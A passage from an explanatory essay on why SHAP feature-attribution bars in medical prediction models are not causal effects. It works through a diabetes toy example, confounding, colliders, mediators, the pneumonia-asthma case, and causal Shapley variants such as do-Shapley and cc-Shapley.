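| The patient skips breakfast | 110 | 0 | 0.27 | Unchanged |
| Insulin lowers his glucose by 40 | 110 | 100 | −15.73 | Unchanged |
| A cure removes the diabetes, if he has it | 110 | 100 | −15.73 | Gone |

Changing only the breakfast entry to 0 raises the score by 0.16 × 100 = 16, which brings the predicted probability of diabetes close to 1. If the patient had skipped breakfast, his glucose would have been 40 lower, because each unit of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4. The lower reading would reduce the score by 0.4 × 40 = 16, exactly cancelling the increase. The breakfast bar of −6.4 correctly describes how the classifier uses the breakfast field, but eating more would not lower the patient's score.

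Insulin lowers the score to −15.73, a probability of about 1 in 7 million. Lowering glucose is a sensible treatment for diabetes, but a patient who had the disease before the injection still has it. A cure would produce the same two numbers, 110 and 100, so the classifier cannot distinguish a cured patient from one who has just had an insulin injection.

A causal graph makes the reason visible. Its arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly influences, and for this test it reads:

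breakfast → glucose ← diabetes

No arrow leads into diabetes, so changing glucose or breakfast cannot change it. Raskutti and colleagues measure a feature's causal relevance by setting the feature to different values and comparing the resulting distributions of the disease. The causal relevance is the largest difference between any two of these distributions. For glucose, the difference is always zero. Among people with an observed reading of 150, 92% have diabetes, but if a doctor raised everyone's glucose to 150 with an infusion, the share of people with diabetes would still be 15%.

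Sarpong and Commey list three sentences similar to ones they say have appeared in published papers. They argue that no standard attribution method supports any of the three without strong extra assumptions. The diabetes chart shows the error in each.

- "Feature i caused the prediction" is defensible for a marginal bar if "prediction" means the software's output, as Janzing and colleagues argue. It is wrong if the reader takes it to mean the patient's condition.
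- "Increasing feature i by 1 unit would change the prediction by φᵢ units" confuses the contribution with the coefficient. The glucose bar is +14.0, but one more unit of glucose adds only 0.4.
- The third calls one feature more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Glucose has a longer bar than breakfast, yet neither has any effect on diabetes.

They therefore judge the first sentence too strictly in the case of marginal SHAP. They also say that Janzing and colleagues' causal reading requires a correct causal graph. The argument about the output does not require one, although a claim about the disease would.

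### Effects of the disease, and features that correct them

Glucose is an example of the most common case in diagnosis, where the feature is an effect of the disease. Fever, rashes and abnormal laboratory values are also usually effects, and the classifier uses them to predict the disease. Such a feature can have a very long bar because the disease strongly affects it. Treating the feature may relieve the patient, but the bar is not evidence that the treatment will stop the disease.

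Breakfast is a suppressor, a feature that improves the prediction by correcting the reading of another feature. In the graph, arrows from breakfast and diabetes both point to glucose, which makes glucose a collider. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the population, but they are associated among people with the same glucose reading, because a large meal and diabetes are competing explanations for that reading.

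The problem is older than SHAP. Martin and Haufe cite a 2014 paper on brain imaging in which Haufe and others observed that even the weights of a linear model highlight suppressors. They also cite 2023 work in which Wilming and others showed that many popular explanation methods can do the same. Shapley values gave the suppressor no relevance in the simple problem that Wilming's group studied, but Martin and Haufe point out that this holds only for that example and one particular approximation. In the diabetes test, both marginal and conditional SHAP give breakfast a negative bar.

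A collider can also reverse the bar of a true cause. Suppose, as an addition to the diabetes test, that obesity doubles a person's odds of diabetes and also raises glucose by 10 in everyone, sick or healthy:

obesity → diabetes → glucose, and obesity → glucose

Doubling the odds adds 0.69 to the log-odds. The classifier must also subtract 0.4 for each of the 10 units of glucose that obesity explains by itself, so the coefficient of obesity is 0.69 − 4.0 = −3.31. Obesity causes diabetes in this population, but it has a large negative weight in the best possible classifier.

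Martin and Haufe found the same reversal in a synthetic example whose three features were body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and average blood sugar. On its own, a high BMI went with a higher probability of diabetes. Once glucose was known, a high BMI went with a lower probability over part of the range, and the Shapley average over all orders of adding the features was negative. They also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. When a second feature acted mostly as a collider, adding it to the model usually changed the first feature's coefficient substantially, so reversals of this kind do not require a specially constructed example.

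### A third variable behind both

A feature can have a long bar because something else causes both the feature and the disease. To show this, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated 20,000 hospital patients from a known causal graph and trained boosted trees to diagnose kidney disease from four features: smoking, high blood pressure, age and whether the patient had an insulin prescription. On 100,000 new patients, the model was well calibrated and ranked a patient with kidney disease above one without it 80% of the time.

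Insulin had the strongest association with the disease of the four features, and in the SHAP chart patients with a prescription had higher predicted risks. Yet in the simulation insulin has no effect on the kidneys:

insulin ← diabetes → kidney disease

Diabetes is the confounder, and the model did not have it as an input, so the insulin prescription served as a proxy for it. Carriero and colleagues note that stopping insulin would not prevent kidney disease and would probably harm the patients. They expect the insulin bar would shrink to almost nothing if diabetes were an input. The length of a confounded bar therefore depends on what the hospital recorded.

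A model built on real patients shows the same pattern. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) examines PREDICT, a model that estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and was built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. One of its features is whether the person takes medication for high blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes the medication, the model estimates a risk of 15%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%.

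The difference is 0.36 in log-odds, so a chart comparing her with an otherwise identical woman without the medication would show a bar of +0.36 for the drug. This does not mean she should stop taking it. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest that earlier high blood pressure, which is not among the model's inputs, led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the patients' risk. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment is itself a risk factor.

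### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known misleading weight in medical machine learning comes from a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die of the disease. The model is prognostic rather than diagnostic, because every patient in the data already had pneumonia.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. High-risk patients would go to hospital, and low-risk patients would be treated at home, which costs less and avoids the dangers of a hospital stay. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the proportion of pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, in which the model gives the higher risk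 to the patient who died.

The project also tested a system that learned readable rules. One of its rules stated that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This contradicts medical knowledge, but the pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. As a graph:

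asthma → intensive care → survival

asthma → death, if untreated

A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse the direction of a bar. Suppose 11% of patients without asthma die, and asthma patients would have a 25% risk of death at home but 5% in intensive care. If all asthma patients go to intensive care, the model learns the 5% risk and gives asthma a weight of −0.85 in log-odds. The weight should be +0.99 for deciding whether to send a patient home. A hospital that relied on the learned weight would send asthma patients home, where their risk of death is 25%.

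The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, since the networks were trained on the same data. They could have repaired this one error, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they had no way of finding other errors like it. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned a negative weight for asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

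Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets with a more accurate kind of readable model. It has the form

score = β₀ + the sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over all features j + a few terms for pairs of features

Each fⱼ is a curve learned from the data, and its average over the patients is zero. Apart from what the pair terms add, a feature's bar is therefore the height of its curve at the patient's value, measured from the average. The data covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and 10.86% of the patients died. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

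| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Curves only | 0.854 |
| Curves and ten pairs of features | 0.858 |

Asthma again had a negative weight in the most accurate model. Good test results don't rule out this error, because the test patients came from the same data and had received the same kind of care. Someone who judged the models by AUC alone would have chosen the model in the last row without noticing the error.

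The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive treatment is again the cause, but they call for further investigation before anyone edits those terms. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the old neural network had probably learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had produced no rules about either.

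Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Without the term, the model predicts the same risk for asthma patients as for otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if asthma patients' untreated risk is higher. If the term is redrawn, the size of the increase has to come from medical judgement, because few asthma patients in the data went without intensive treatment.

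Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the original model is correct for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they receive, and under that care patients with asthma do die less often.

### How earlier treatment gets into the bars

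The pneumonia model had no feature for intensive care, so the asthma bar included the effect of that treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues describe three common ways of handling treatment in a prediction model. Each has what they call a causal blind spot, and none reliably estimates the risk a patient would have with or without the treatment.

Developers can include the treatment as a feature, as PREDICT does with blood-pressure medication, or train the model only on people who do not take the drug. A model trained this second way would again give the 75-year-old woman a risk of about 11%, because it would learn from people who were healthy enough not to need the medication. Some developers instead train only on people who received the treatment. A review of models for patients on a heart-lung support machine found 58 studies, and all of them did this. Eleven stated that their main aim was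 to help doctors decide whether to start the treatment.

The remaining option is to ignore treatment. The model then predicts the risk under whatever care patients were receiving. QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers did not account for people who started taking statins during those ten years. A patient may therefore have a low score because similar people began treatment later, and that would be a poor reason to withhold statins from him.

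Acting on a model's predictions can also change the bars for the next model. If hospitals had followed the pneumonia model and sent asthma patients home, more of those patients would presumably have died, and a model trained on the new records might have given asthma a positive weight, even though the biology of asthma had not changed. Van Geloven and colleagues call this general problem the prediction paradox, because predictions that guide treatment change the medical practice they were based on.

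In diagnosis, the relevant treatment is any that the patient received before the test. Insulin lowered the diabetes patient's score to almost zero, but the patient still had diabetes. A classifier trained on untreated patients will miss the disease in this way whenever a drug suppresses the sign it relies on.

### Records of what the doctor thought

Some features describe the care and only indirectly the patient. In the pneumonia data, most patients had a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure of kidney function. The zero meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The model lowered the predicted risk for these patients, and Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy:

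test ordered ← doctor's impression ← patient's condition → death

Whether a test is missing can help predict the disease, because it partly reflects what the doctor saw at the bedside. But cancelling the test would not protect a patient from the disease. The feature's weight may also be unreliable in a hospital that orders the test for every patient on admission, since the order then no longer depends on the doctor's impression.

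Heart rate was coded the same way. The recorded value was 0 for 91% of patients, and nobody had a value between 40 and 120, so staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero. A chart for one of these patients would label the bar "heart rate 0". A reader who did not know the convention might think the patient's heart had stopped or the model had made an error.

If a diagnostic classifier's inputs include whether a doctor ordered a scan for a particular disease, that input may have the longest bar even though ordering a scan doesn't cause the disease. The score then partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion, and the doctor may mistake it for independent confirmation.

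### Which patients are in the data?

Selecting patients can create an association that does not exist in the wider population. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, older people have a higher risk of kidney disease. The model nevertheless gave older patients lower scores, because the data included only people in hospital:

age → hospital admission ← kidney disease

Hospital admission is a collider, and restricting the data to hospital patients has the same effect as knowing whether each person was admitted. Older people are in hospital for many reasons, while a younger patient is more likely to have kidney disease. Carriero and colleagues point out that the reversed bar describes the hospital's patients correctly and may help the model in similar hospitals. A bar's unexpected direction alone therefore does not show that the model is faulty.

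Van Geloven and colleagues describe the obesity paradox, in which obesity is associated with a lower risk of death in several models of patients with heart conditions. One explanation is that obesity is a major cause of heart conditions, so heart patients without obesity are more likely to have another, more dangerous cause, such as a genetic defect.

This can happen even if obesity is harmful. Suppose 10% of people carry a dangerous gene, whether or not they are obese, and that the gene and obesity each always lead to a heart condition. Suppose also that the risk of death is 5% without the gene and 20% with it, and that obesity adds 3 percentage points to either risk.

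| Risk of death | Not obese | Obese |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| Patients with a heart condition | 20% | 9.5% |

Every heart patient without obesity carries the gene, compared with one in ten of those with obesity. In a model of heart patients, obesity gets a weight of −0.87, but in a model of the whole population it would get +0.41. Advising patients to gain weight would raise their risk of death by 3 percentage points without changing whether they carry the gene. If the hospital recorded the gene and used it as a feature, obesity would no longer appear protective, because among carriers, 23% of patients with obesity die, compared with 20% of those without.

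### Short bars for real causes

A cause can also have a short bar, or one that points the wrong way, because the model includes something that the cause brings about. Smoking causes kidney disease in Carriero and colleagues' simulation, but only by raising blood pressure:

smoking → high blood pressure → kidney disease

Of the four features, smoking contributed least to the predictions. It adds little once the model has a patient's blood pressure, because the blood pressure reading already reflects smoking's effect. High blood pressure is a mediator here, a variable through which a cause acts. Someone who read the chart as a list of causes would drop smoking from a prevention campaign, even though quitting would lower the risk in this simulation.

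This error nearly affected public policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. A study of the records of more than 17 million British adults analyzed many risk factors for death from COVID-19 together, and smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes and which may lead to death, and adjusting for them can hide part of smoking's harm. The study warned against a causal interpretation, but van Geloven and colleagues report that policymakers at first thought smoking was protective, and that France nearly excluded smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people.

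Epidemiologists call this misreading the Table 2 fallacy, a name Westreich and Greenland introduced in 2013. The second table of a medical paper often lists a coefficient for every variable in a regression, and readers may treat each one as that variable's effect. Carriero and colleagues explain that the assumptions needed for a causal interpretation usually hold for at most one variable in the model, such as the treatment under study.

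The graph for smoking shows why one model can rarely estimate the full effect of two variables. To estimate the full effect of smoking, the analyst has to leave out blood pressure, because smoking acts partly through it. To estimate the effect of blood pressure, the analyst may have to include smoking, because smoking may also damage the kidneys in other ways. If a table lists the coefficients from a regression with both variables, the one for blood pressure can give its full effect, but the one for smoking covers only the part that does not pass through blood pressure.

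A feature-weight chart presents the same coefficients as bars, so it is easy to misread in the same way. Carriero and colleagues stress that their conclusion also applies to models simple enough for anyone to read in full, because such models learn associations too.

### A simulation with known effects

With real patients, the true effect of each feature is rarely known, so explanations like the one for asthma rest partly on medical judgement. A simulation removes this uncertainty. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP's developer Scott Lundberg, describe one in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation. They simulated 10,000 customers who either renew a subscription or let it lapse, trained boosted trees on eight features, and compared the SHAP values with the effects they had written into the simulation.

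The three longest global bars were for the discount, advertising spending and the number of bugs the customer had reported. The table compares the bars for these and two other features with the features' true effects.

| Feature | Higher values in the model | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Lower the prediction | Small increase |
| Advertising spending | Raise the prediction | None |
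| Bugs reported | Raise the prediction | None |
| State of the economy | Raise the prediction | Increase |
| Sales calls | Raise the prediction too little | Increase |

A manager who acted on the three longest bars would cut discounts, spend more on advertising and welcome bug reports. Cutting discounts would slightly reduce renewals, and the other two steps would have no effect. Encountering bugs, as opposed to reporting them, makes customers less likely to renew.

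A hidden variable, how much the customer needs the product, affects both discounts and bug reports. Customers who need the product more report more bugs and renew more often, while sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem uninterested. In the simulation's code, raising the discount from zero to the 50% maximum increases the log-odds of renewal by only 0.175 if nothing else changes. One extra unit of need, roughly a standard deviation, increases them by 1.26. The model has no feature for need, so the discount bar mostly reflects need, with the sign reversed.

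Advertising has a different problem, because its confounders are in the model. The company spends more on customers who use the product often or have recently had an upgrade, and both increase renewals. Boosted trees tend toward simple solutions, so they can use advertising spending as a summary of the two real causes. The result doesn't look suspicious, and Dillon and colleagues remark that a company might discover the mistake only after spending the money.

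Sales calls resemble smoking in the kidney simulation. According to the code, one more call raises the log-odds of renewal by about 0.27, but only 0.035 of that is direct. The rest passes through other variables, mainly the customer's contacts with the company and need for the product. The number of contacts is also a feature, so part of the calls' effect is attributed to it.

The model did estimate the effect of the economy well. In the simulation, the economy is unrelated to the other features and to the hidden variables, so its bar doesn't reflect their effects. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is uncommon in practice, although an experiment can create it by assigning a feature's values at random.

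They also tried double machine learning, a method designed to estimate causal effects. It removes from both the feature and the outcome whatever the other variables can predict, then relates the two remainders. With this method, they correctly found no evidence that advertising had an effect (p = 0.85). But they wrongly estimated a large negative effect for discounts, because nobody had measured the customers' need for the product. The error in the discount bar therefore comes from the data as well as from how people read SHAP, and a better formula for the bars cannot supply the missing variable.

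## Can knowledge of causes repair the chart?

A causal graph can show which associations come from a shared effect, such as the one between breakfast and diabetes among people with the same glucose reading, but it cannot supply a variable that nobody measured. Several research groups have built causal information into Shapley values. Their methods still reveal the features one at a time and average what each one adds. They differ in which orders they allow, which features they set by intervention, and whether they explain the classifier's output or the disease itself.

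### Three ways to use the graph

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, change only the set of orders, keeping those in which causes come before their effects. In the diabetes test, breakfast influences glucose, so only the order with breakfast first remains. Learning that the patient ate 100 leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%, and learning that his glucose is 150 then raises it to 57%. Breakfast therefore gets a bar of 0 and glucose gets +0.42.

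The method drops symmetry, the rule that two features which always add the same amount get equal bars. This lets it use incomplete knowledge of causes. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains that an analyst who knows only that one feature is a cause of the others can put that feature first and average over all orders of the rest.

Martin and Haufe found an inconsistency in how this method treats features two steps away from the disease. If smoking damages the kidneys by raising blood pressure, smoking comes first in the causal order and gets credit for everything it predicts alone. If an infection causes fever through inflammation, fever comes last, and its bar is zero because it adds no information once the inflammation is known, even though fever alone also helps predict the infection.

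In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) set the known features by intervention, let the features that depend on them change, and average the classifier's output. Setting everyone's breakfast to 100 raises the average glucose from 115 to 131, but the average predicted probability stays at 15%. Setting glucose to 150 doesn't change what people ate, and the average predicted probability becomes 94%. The resulting bars are about +0.60 for glucose and −0.18 for breakfast. The negative breakfast bar correctly describes the classifier, which subtracts from its score for a large breakfast. Martin and Haufe consider the bar false, and they are right if it is meant to describe diabetes.

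Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the classifier's output with the real outcome. Their do-Shapley value is:

φᵢ = the sum, over all sets S of features without i, of w(S) × {E[Y | do(S, i)] − E[Y | do(S)]}

Y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, w(S) is the usual Shapley weight, and do(S, i) means setting feature i and the features in S to the patient's values. (Martin and Haufe misprint the last term as an intervention on feature i alone.) The bar measures how much setting this feature to the patient's value would change the risk of disease, averaged over which other features are also set.

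Jung and colleagues prove that this is the only measure with four properties they consider desirable. One is that a feature with no causal influence on the outcome gets zero. In the diabetes test, neither feature influences the disease, so both bars are zero. That is causally correct, but it doesn't help a doctor understand the diagnosis.

### Making do-Shapley values practical

The do-Shapley formula needs a causal estimate for every set of features, and each estimate may require its own derivation and statistical models. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) avoid this by training one model of the whole causal system. They fit an equation for each variable, following the arrows of a given graph, and then simulate any intervention by fixing some variables and recalculating the rest.

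They also skip redundant sets. If smoking damages the kidneys only by raising blood pressure, fixing both smoking and blood pressure has the same effect as fixing blood pressure alone, so one simulation covers both cases. In a test with 100 variables and a simple linear model, training took 16 seconds. Explaining one case with 1,000 random orders took about 21 minutes, compared with 26 without the shortcuts. Twenty-one minutes is slow for a consultation but possible for an occasional audit.

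Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, group all sets of features that have the same effect and calculate the bars exactly from one value per group. The number of groups depends on the causal graph. For 20 features, it can range from 20 to about a million.

### Why breakfast now gets zero

Martin and Haufe's own method, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, sets the other features from outside but only observes the feature whose bar it is computing:

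φᵢ = the sum, over all sets S of features without i, of w(S) × {E[Y | xᵢ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]}

Here xᵢ is the patient's observed value of feature i. The bar measures how much observing this feature reveals about the disease when someone has fixed the values of the other features.

For breakfast, the calculation has two parts:

1. With nothing else known, 15% of people who ate 100 have diabetes, the same as in the whole population. Breakfast adds 0.
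2. With glucose set to 150, as in the infusion example earlier, the reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so a large meal cannot explain it away. Whatever people ate, their risk stays at 15%, and breakfast again adds 0.

The ordinary conditional calculation has −0.36 in the second part, because it observes the glucose reading instead of setting it.

Glucose alone raises the probability from 15% to 92%, a gain of 0.77. With breakfast set to 100, glucose raises it from 15% to 57%, a gain of 0.42. Nothing in the graph influences breakfast, so setting it gives the same result as observing it, and the average gain is +0.59, as in the conditional chart. The information about breakfast affects the chart only through the length of the glucose bar.

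The table compares the methods for this patient on the probability scale.

| Method | What it sets from outside | What it explains | Glucose | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Nothing | Disease | +0.59 | −0.18 |
| Asymmetric | Nothing, but causes come first | Disease | +0.42 | 0 |
| Causal | All known features | Classifier | +0.60 | −0.18 |
| do-Shapley | All known features | Disease | 0 | 0 |
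| cc-Shapley | All known features except the one being scored | Disease | +0.59 | 0 |

For the conditional and asymmetric methods, "disease" and "classifier" give the same bars here, because this classifier returns the exact probability of diabetes.

The cc-Shapley bars no longer add up to the patient's result. Starting from 15% and adding 0.59 gives 74%, although his probability is 57%. Martin and Haufe accept this as a consequence of treating the scored feature differently from the others, but anyone used to an ordinary SHAP chart will expect the bars to add up.

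The zero for breakfast also describes the disease, not the software. If an analyst replaces Y with the classifier's log-odds in the same formula, breakfast gets a bar of −3.2. A hospital would need that bar to find out whether its software relies on breakfast, so cc-Shapley is the wrong chart for checking a particular classifier.

### Glucose is still not a cause

Glucose keeps its long bar, although high glucose is an effect of diabetes, not a cause. Martin and Haufe's method deliberately counts non-causal associations between the scored feature and the disease, because otherwise symptoms and test results would disappear from the chart, as they do with do-Shapley values.

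A confounded feature can keep its bar for the same reason. In the kidney simulation described earlier, an insulin prescription is a sign of diabetes, so observing one changes the expected risk, and insulin gets a bar even though it does no harm. A cc-Shapley chart removes the bars of features that only correct for other features, but a reader still can't use it as a list of things to treat.

### Tests on other data

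In the earlier example, a high body mass index (BMI) had a negative Shapley value. Its cc-Shapley value is positive, in line with medical knowledge. In Martin and Haufe's random linear systems, setting a collider from outside instead of observing it left the other feature's coefficient almost unchanged.

Their real data come from a 2005 study of proteins that influence one another inside cells. They used eight proteins with a published causal graph, sorted each concentration into three levels, and predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from the other seven. When the protein PKC was considered alone, a high level was associated with slightly more PKA. The ordinary Shapley values for PKC were mixed or negative, and many high values of another protein, P38, had negative bars. With cc-Shapley, PKC still had a slight positive relation to PKA, and the results were closer to what each protein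 showed when considered alone. A third protein, Jnk, looked similar under both methods.

PKC and PKA are connected through several colliders in the published graph, which makes collider bias a plausible explanation for the difference. But nobody knows the correct bars for these proteins, so the result shows only that the two methods differ, not that cc-Shapley is right. Martin and Haufe also calculated the bars for 10,000 artificial cells, drawn from a causal model they had fitted to the measurements using the same graph. The test therefore isn't independent evidence for the graph, and it involved no diagnosis.

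### Can one factor at a time do the job?

A simpler remedy needs no graph. Univariate importance compares the risk among people with the patient's value of one feature with the average risk:

E[Y | xᵢ] − E[Y]

For the diabetes patient, this gives 0 for breakfast and +0.77 for glucose. A suppressor that is unrelated to the disease always gets zero, because the calculation treats each feature separately. Martin and Haufe mention several earlier proposals that amount to this remedy.

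The glucose bar overstates what the reading shows about this patient because it doesn't account for his large breakfast. The bars fail more seriously when features matter only in combination. Suppose a disease occurs in people who carry exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population carries each variant, independently of the other.

| | Without variant B | With variant B |
|---|---|---|
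| Without variant A | 0% | 100% |
| With variant A | 100% | 0% |

Knowing about either variant alone leaves the risk at 50%, so both univariate bars are zero, although together the variants determine who gets the disease. For someone who carries only variant A, cc-Shapley gives +0.25 for the presence of A and +0.25 for the absence of B. (Martin and Haufe's own example multiplies two features that are each 0 or 1, but it doesn't show the problem. If the first feature is 1, the average outcome rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so its univariate importance is not zero.)

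Univariate importance doesn't remove confounders either, so insulin would still have a long bar in the kidney example. But the method is a useful check beside an ordinary chart. If a feature has a long bar in one chart and none in the other, the analyst should look for a suppressor or an interaction.

### When the records have to supply the graph

The protein researchers had a published graph, but a hospital usually doesn't. Causal discovery algorithms estimate one from the data. Hou, Rabbani and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction*, applied two such algorithms to the records of 7,333 people in All of Us, a research programme supported by the US National Institutes of Health. Of these people, 4,799 had heart failure and 2,534 had no cardiovascular disease. The data covered 33 variables, including age, weight, blood pressure and laboratory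 values.

DirectLiNGAM assumes that every influence is linear, that the noise does not follow a bell curve, and that there are no hidden confounders. It looks for the variable that best explains the others while leaving unexplained remainders unrelated to it, places that variable first, and repeats the search. NOTEARS-MLP predicts each variable from the rest using small neural networks, which can also represent nonlinear influences, and penalises any set of arrows that forms a loop.

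Both algorithms need a continuous outcome, so Hou and colleagues trained another neural network to predict heart failure and used its score instead of the diagnosis. They stopped training when the network reached 90% accuracy and excluded the patients it misclassified. They then used rank correlation to compare the strength of each variable's causal link with its importance in a boosted-tree classifier. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical.

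| Rank correlation with boosted-tree importance | Causes of heart failure | Effects of heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS-MLP | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DirectLiNGAM | 0.63 (not significant) | 0.73 |

In the NOTEARS-MLP graph, importance follows causal strength closely, but it does so equally well for causes and effects. Hou and colleagues conclude that importance scores do not distinguish between the two. So even if this graph were correct, a long bar would not show whether a feature is a cause or an effect.

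The graphs themselves are doubtful. DirectLiNGAM made age the strongest effect of heart failure, although an illness cannot change a person's age. NOTEARS-MLP made age the strongest cause. Of the 22 variables linked to heart failure in both graphs, nine are causes in one and effects in the other. These include blood glucose and creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Creatinine is the strongest cause in DirectLiNGAM's graph but an effect in NOTEARS-MLP's. The paper's table lists weight as a cause in DirectLiNGAM's graph, but its discussion calls weight an effect.

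Hou and colleagues prefer NOTEARS-MLP, partly because its result for age agrees with medical knowledge. That is a sensible reason to reject the other graph, but the deciding information came from medicine, not from the records. Age is also an easy case, since medical knowledge doesn't settle the causal direction for most laboratory values so clearly. A correct arrow for age does not show that the others are correct.

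Replacing the diagnosis with a score also puts impossible arrows in both graphs. These arrows run from the score to laboratory values, but the network calculates the score from the patient's features, so the score cannot influence them. The network and the boosted trees also learned from the same patients which features predict heart failure, so some agreement between the rankings was likely anyway. Excluding misclassified patients removed many of the cases in which the features and the diagnosis disagreed. The correlations of about 0.9 are therefore weak evidence that important features are causes.

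Martin and Haufe had better results with DirectLiNGAM in their random linear systems, but they had generated those data to match the algorithm's assumptions of linear influences, no hidden confounders and noise that does not follow a bell curve.

### The same patient with a different graph

If the causal graph is wrong, the causal bars will be wrong too. Suppose an analyst believes that breakfast influences glucose and that both influence diabetes. A model with these arrows can reproduce the patient records of the diabetes test exactly. In that model, breakfast lowers the risk of diabetes directly and happens to raise it by the same amount through glucose. The records are evidence against the graph only if the analyst assumes that such a coincidence does not occur.

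| Assumed graph | do-Shapley (glucose, breakfast) | cc-Shapley (glucose, breakfast) |
|---|---|---|
| breakfast → glucose ← diabetes | 0, 0 | +0.59, 0 |
| breakfast → glucose → diabetes, and breakfast → diabetes | +0.60, −0.18 | +0.59, −0.18 |

If the graph is wrong, both methods again give breakfast a negative bar. This bar is more dangerous than in an ordinary chart, because the label "causal" may lead readers to believe that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their technique is sensitive to errors in the graph.

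Unmeasured confounders can also make the bars impossible to calculate. If a hospital did not record diabetes and the analyst cannot rule out that insulin harms the kidneys, the records could be explained either by insulin doing harm or by diabetes accounting for the whole association. Data from more patients would not help to decide between these explanations. Jung and colleagues show that do-Shapley values can be calculated from records if no feature shares a hidden cause with a variable it directly influences, a condition that insulin fails here. Witter and colleagues prove that it is enough to check whether the effect of each single feature can be determined. For 20 features, that takes 20 checks instead of about a million. The checks assume that the graph is right, so passing them doesn't prove that it is.

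cc-Shapley requires even more. Martin and Haufe assume that no hidden confounders exist at all, which they admit is usually an oversimplification. With 20 features, each feature also has more than 500,000 possible sets of other features, and the method as published fits two models for each set.

Supporters of causal methods can reply that ordinary charts rest on unstated assumptions too. Jung and colleagues point out that marginal Shapley values match do-Shapley values for a model's output only if the features do not influence one another. Parafita and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Marginal SHAP changes a person's education without changing their seniority, which depends partly on education. Conditional SHAP adjusts the person's likely age to match their education, although getting a degree does not change anyone's age.

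This reply is convincing when someone reads the bars as the effect of changing the patient. It is less convincing when the chart describes only the software, because changing an input field has the same effect on the score whatever the causal graph looks like. For claims about the patient, a published graph lets a cardiologist dispute a specific arrow, while an ordinary chart gives her nothing comparable to dispute.

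### When only a trial or a causal study will do

A doctor who wants to know whether changing a feature would help the patient cannot find out by recalculating the bars if the causal graph is disputed or a likely confounder is missing. Carriero and colleagues describe randomised experiments as the generally accepted gold standard for causal evidence in medicine. When chance decides who gets a treatment, neither the doctor's impression nor an unrecorded illness can influence that decision. A causal Shapley method removes such influences only in a model.

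Some experiments would be unethical or impossible, such as withholding needed insulin to study patients' kidneys or assigning people to smoke for twenty years. Carriero and colleagues say that researchers may then study causal effects with methods designed for non-randomised data. Such a study starts with one specific change, such as stopping smoking, and one outcome. The researchers choose which variables to measure and adjust for with that change in mind.

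A feature-weight chart has no equivalent of this step, because all its bars come from the same set of features. According to Carriero and colleagues, even building causal knowledge into a model does not usually justify interpreting more than one of its variables causally. A hospital that wanted to know the causal effect of each of 20 features might therefore need 20 separate analyses, some of which would require data it had never collected.

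## Do readers take the bars for causes, and do the bars improve diagnosis?

A long bar for a blood-pressure drug describes the model, but a patient who reads it as evidence that the drug causes disease could be harmed by stopping the drug. Researchers have tested how easily people draw causal conclusions from ordinary charts and from explanations of AI predictions. Others have measured whether bars and similar explanations help people diagnose patients.

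### Causal impressions from ordinary charts

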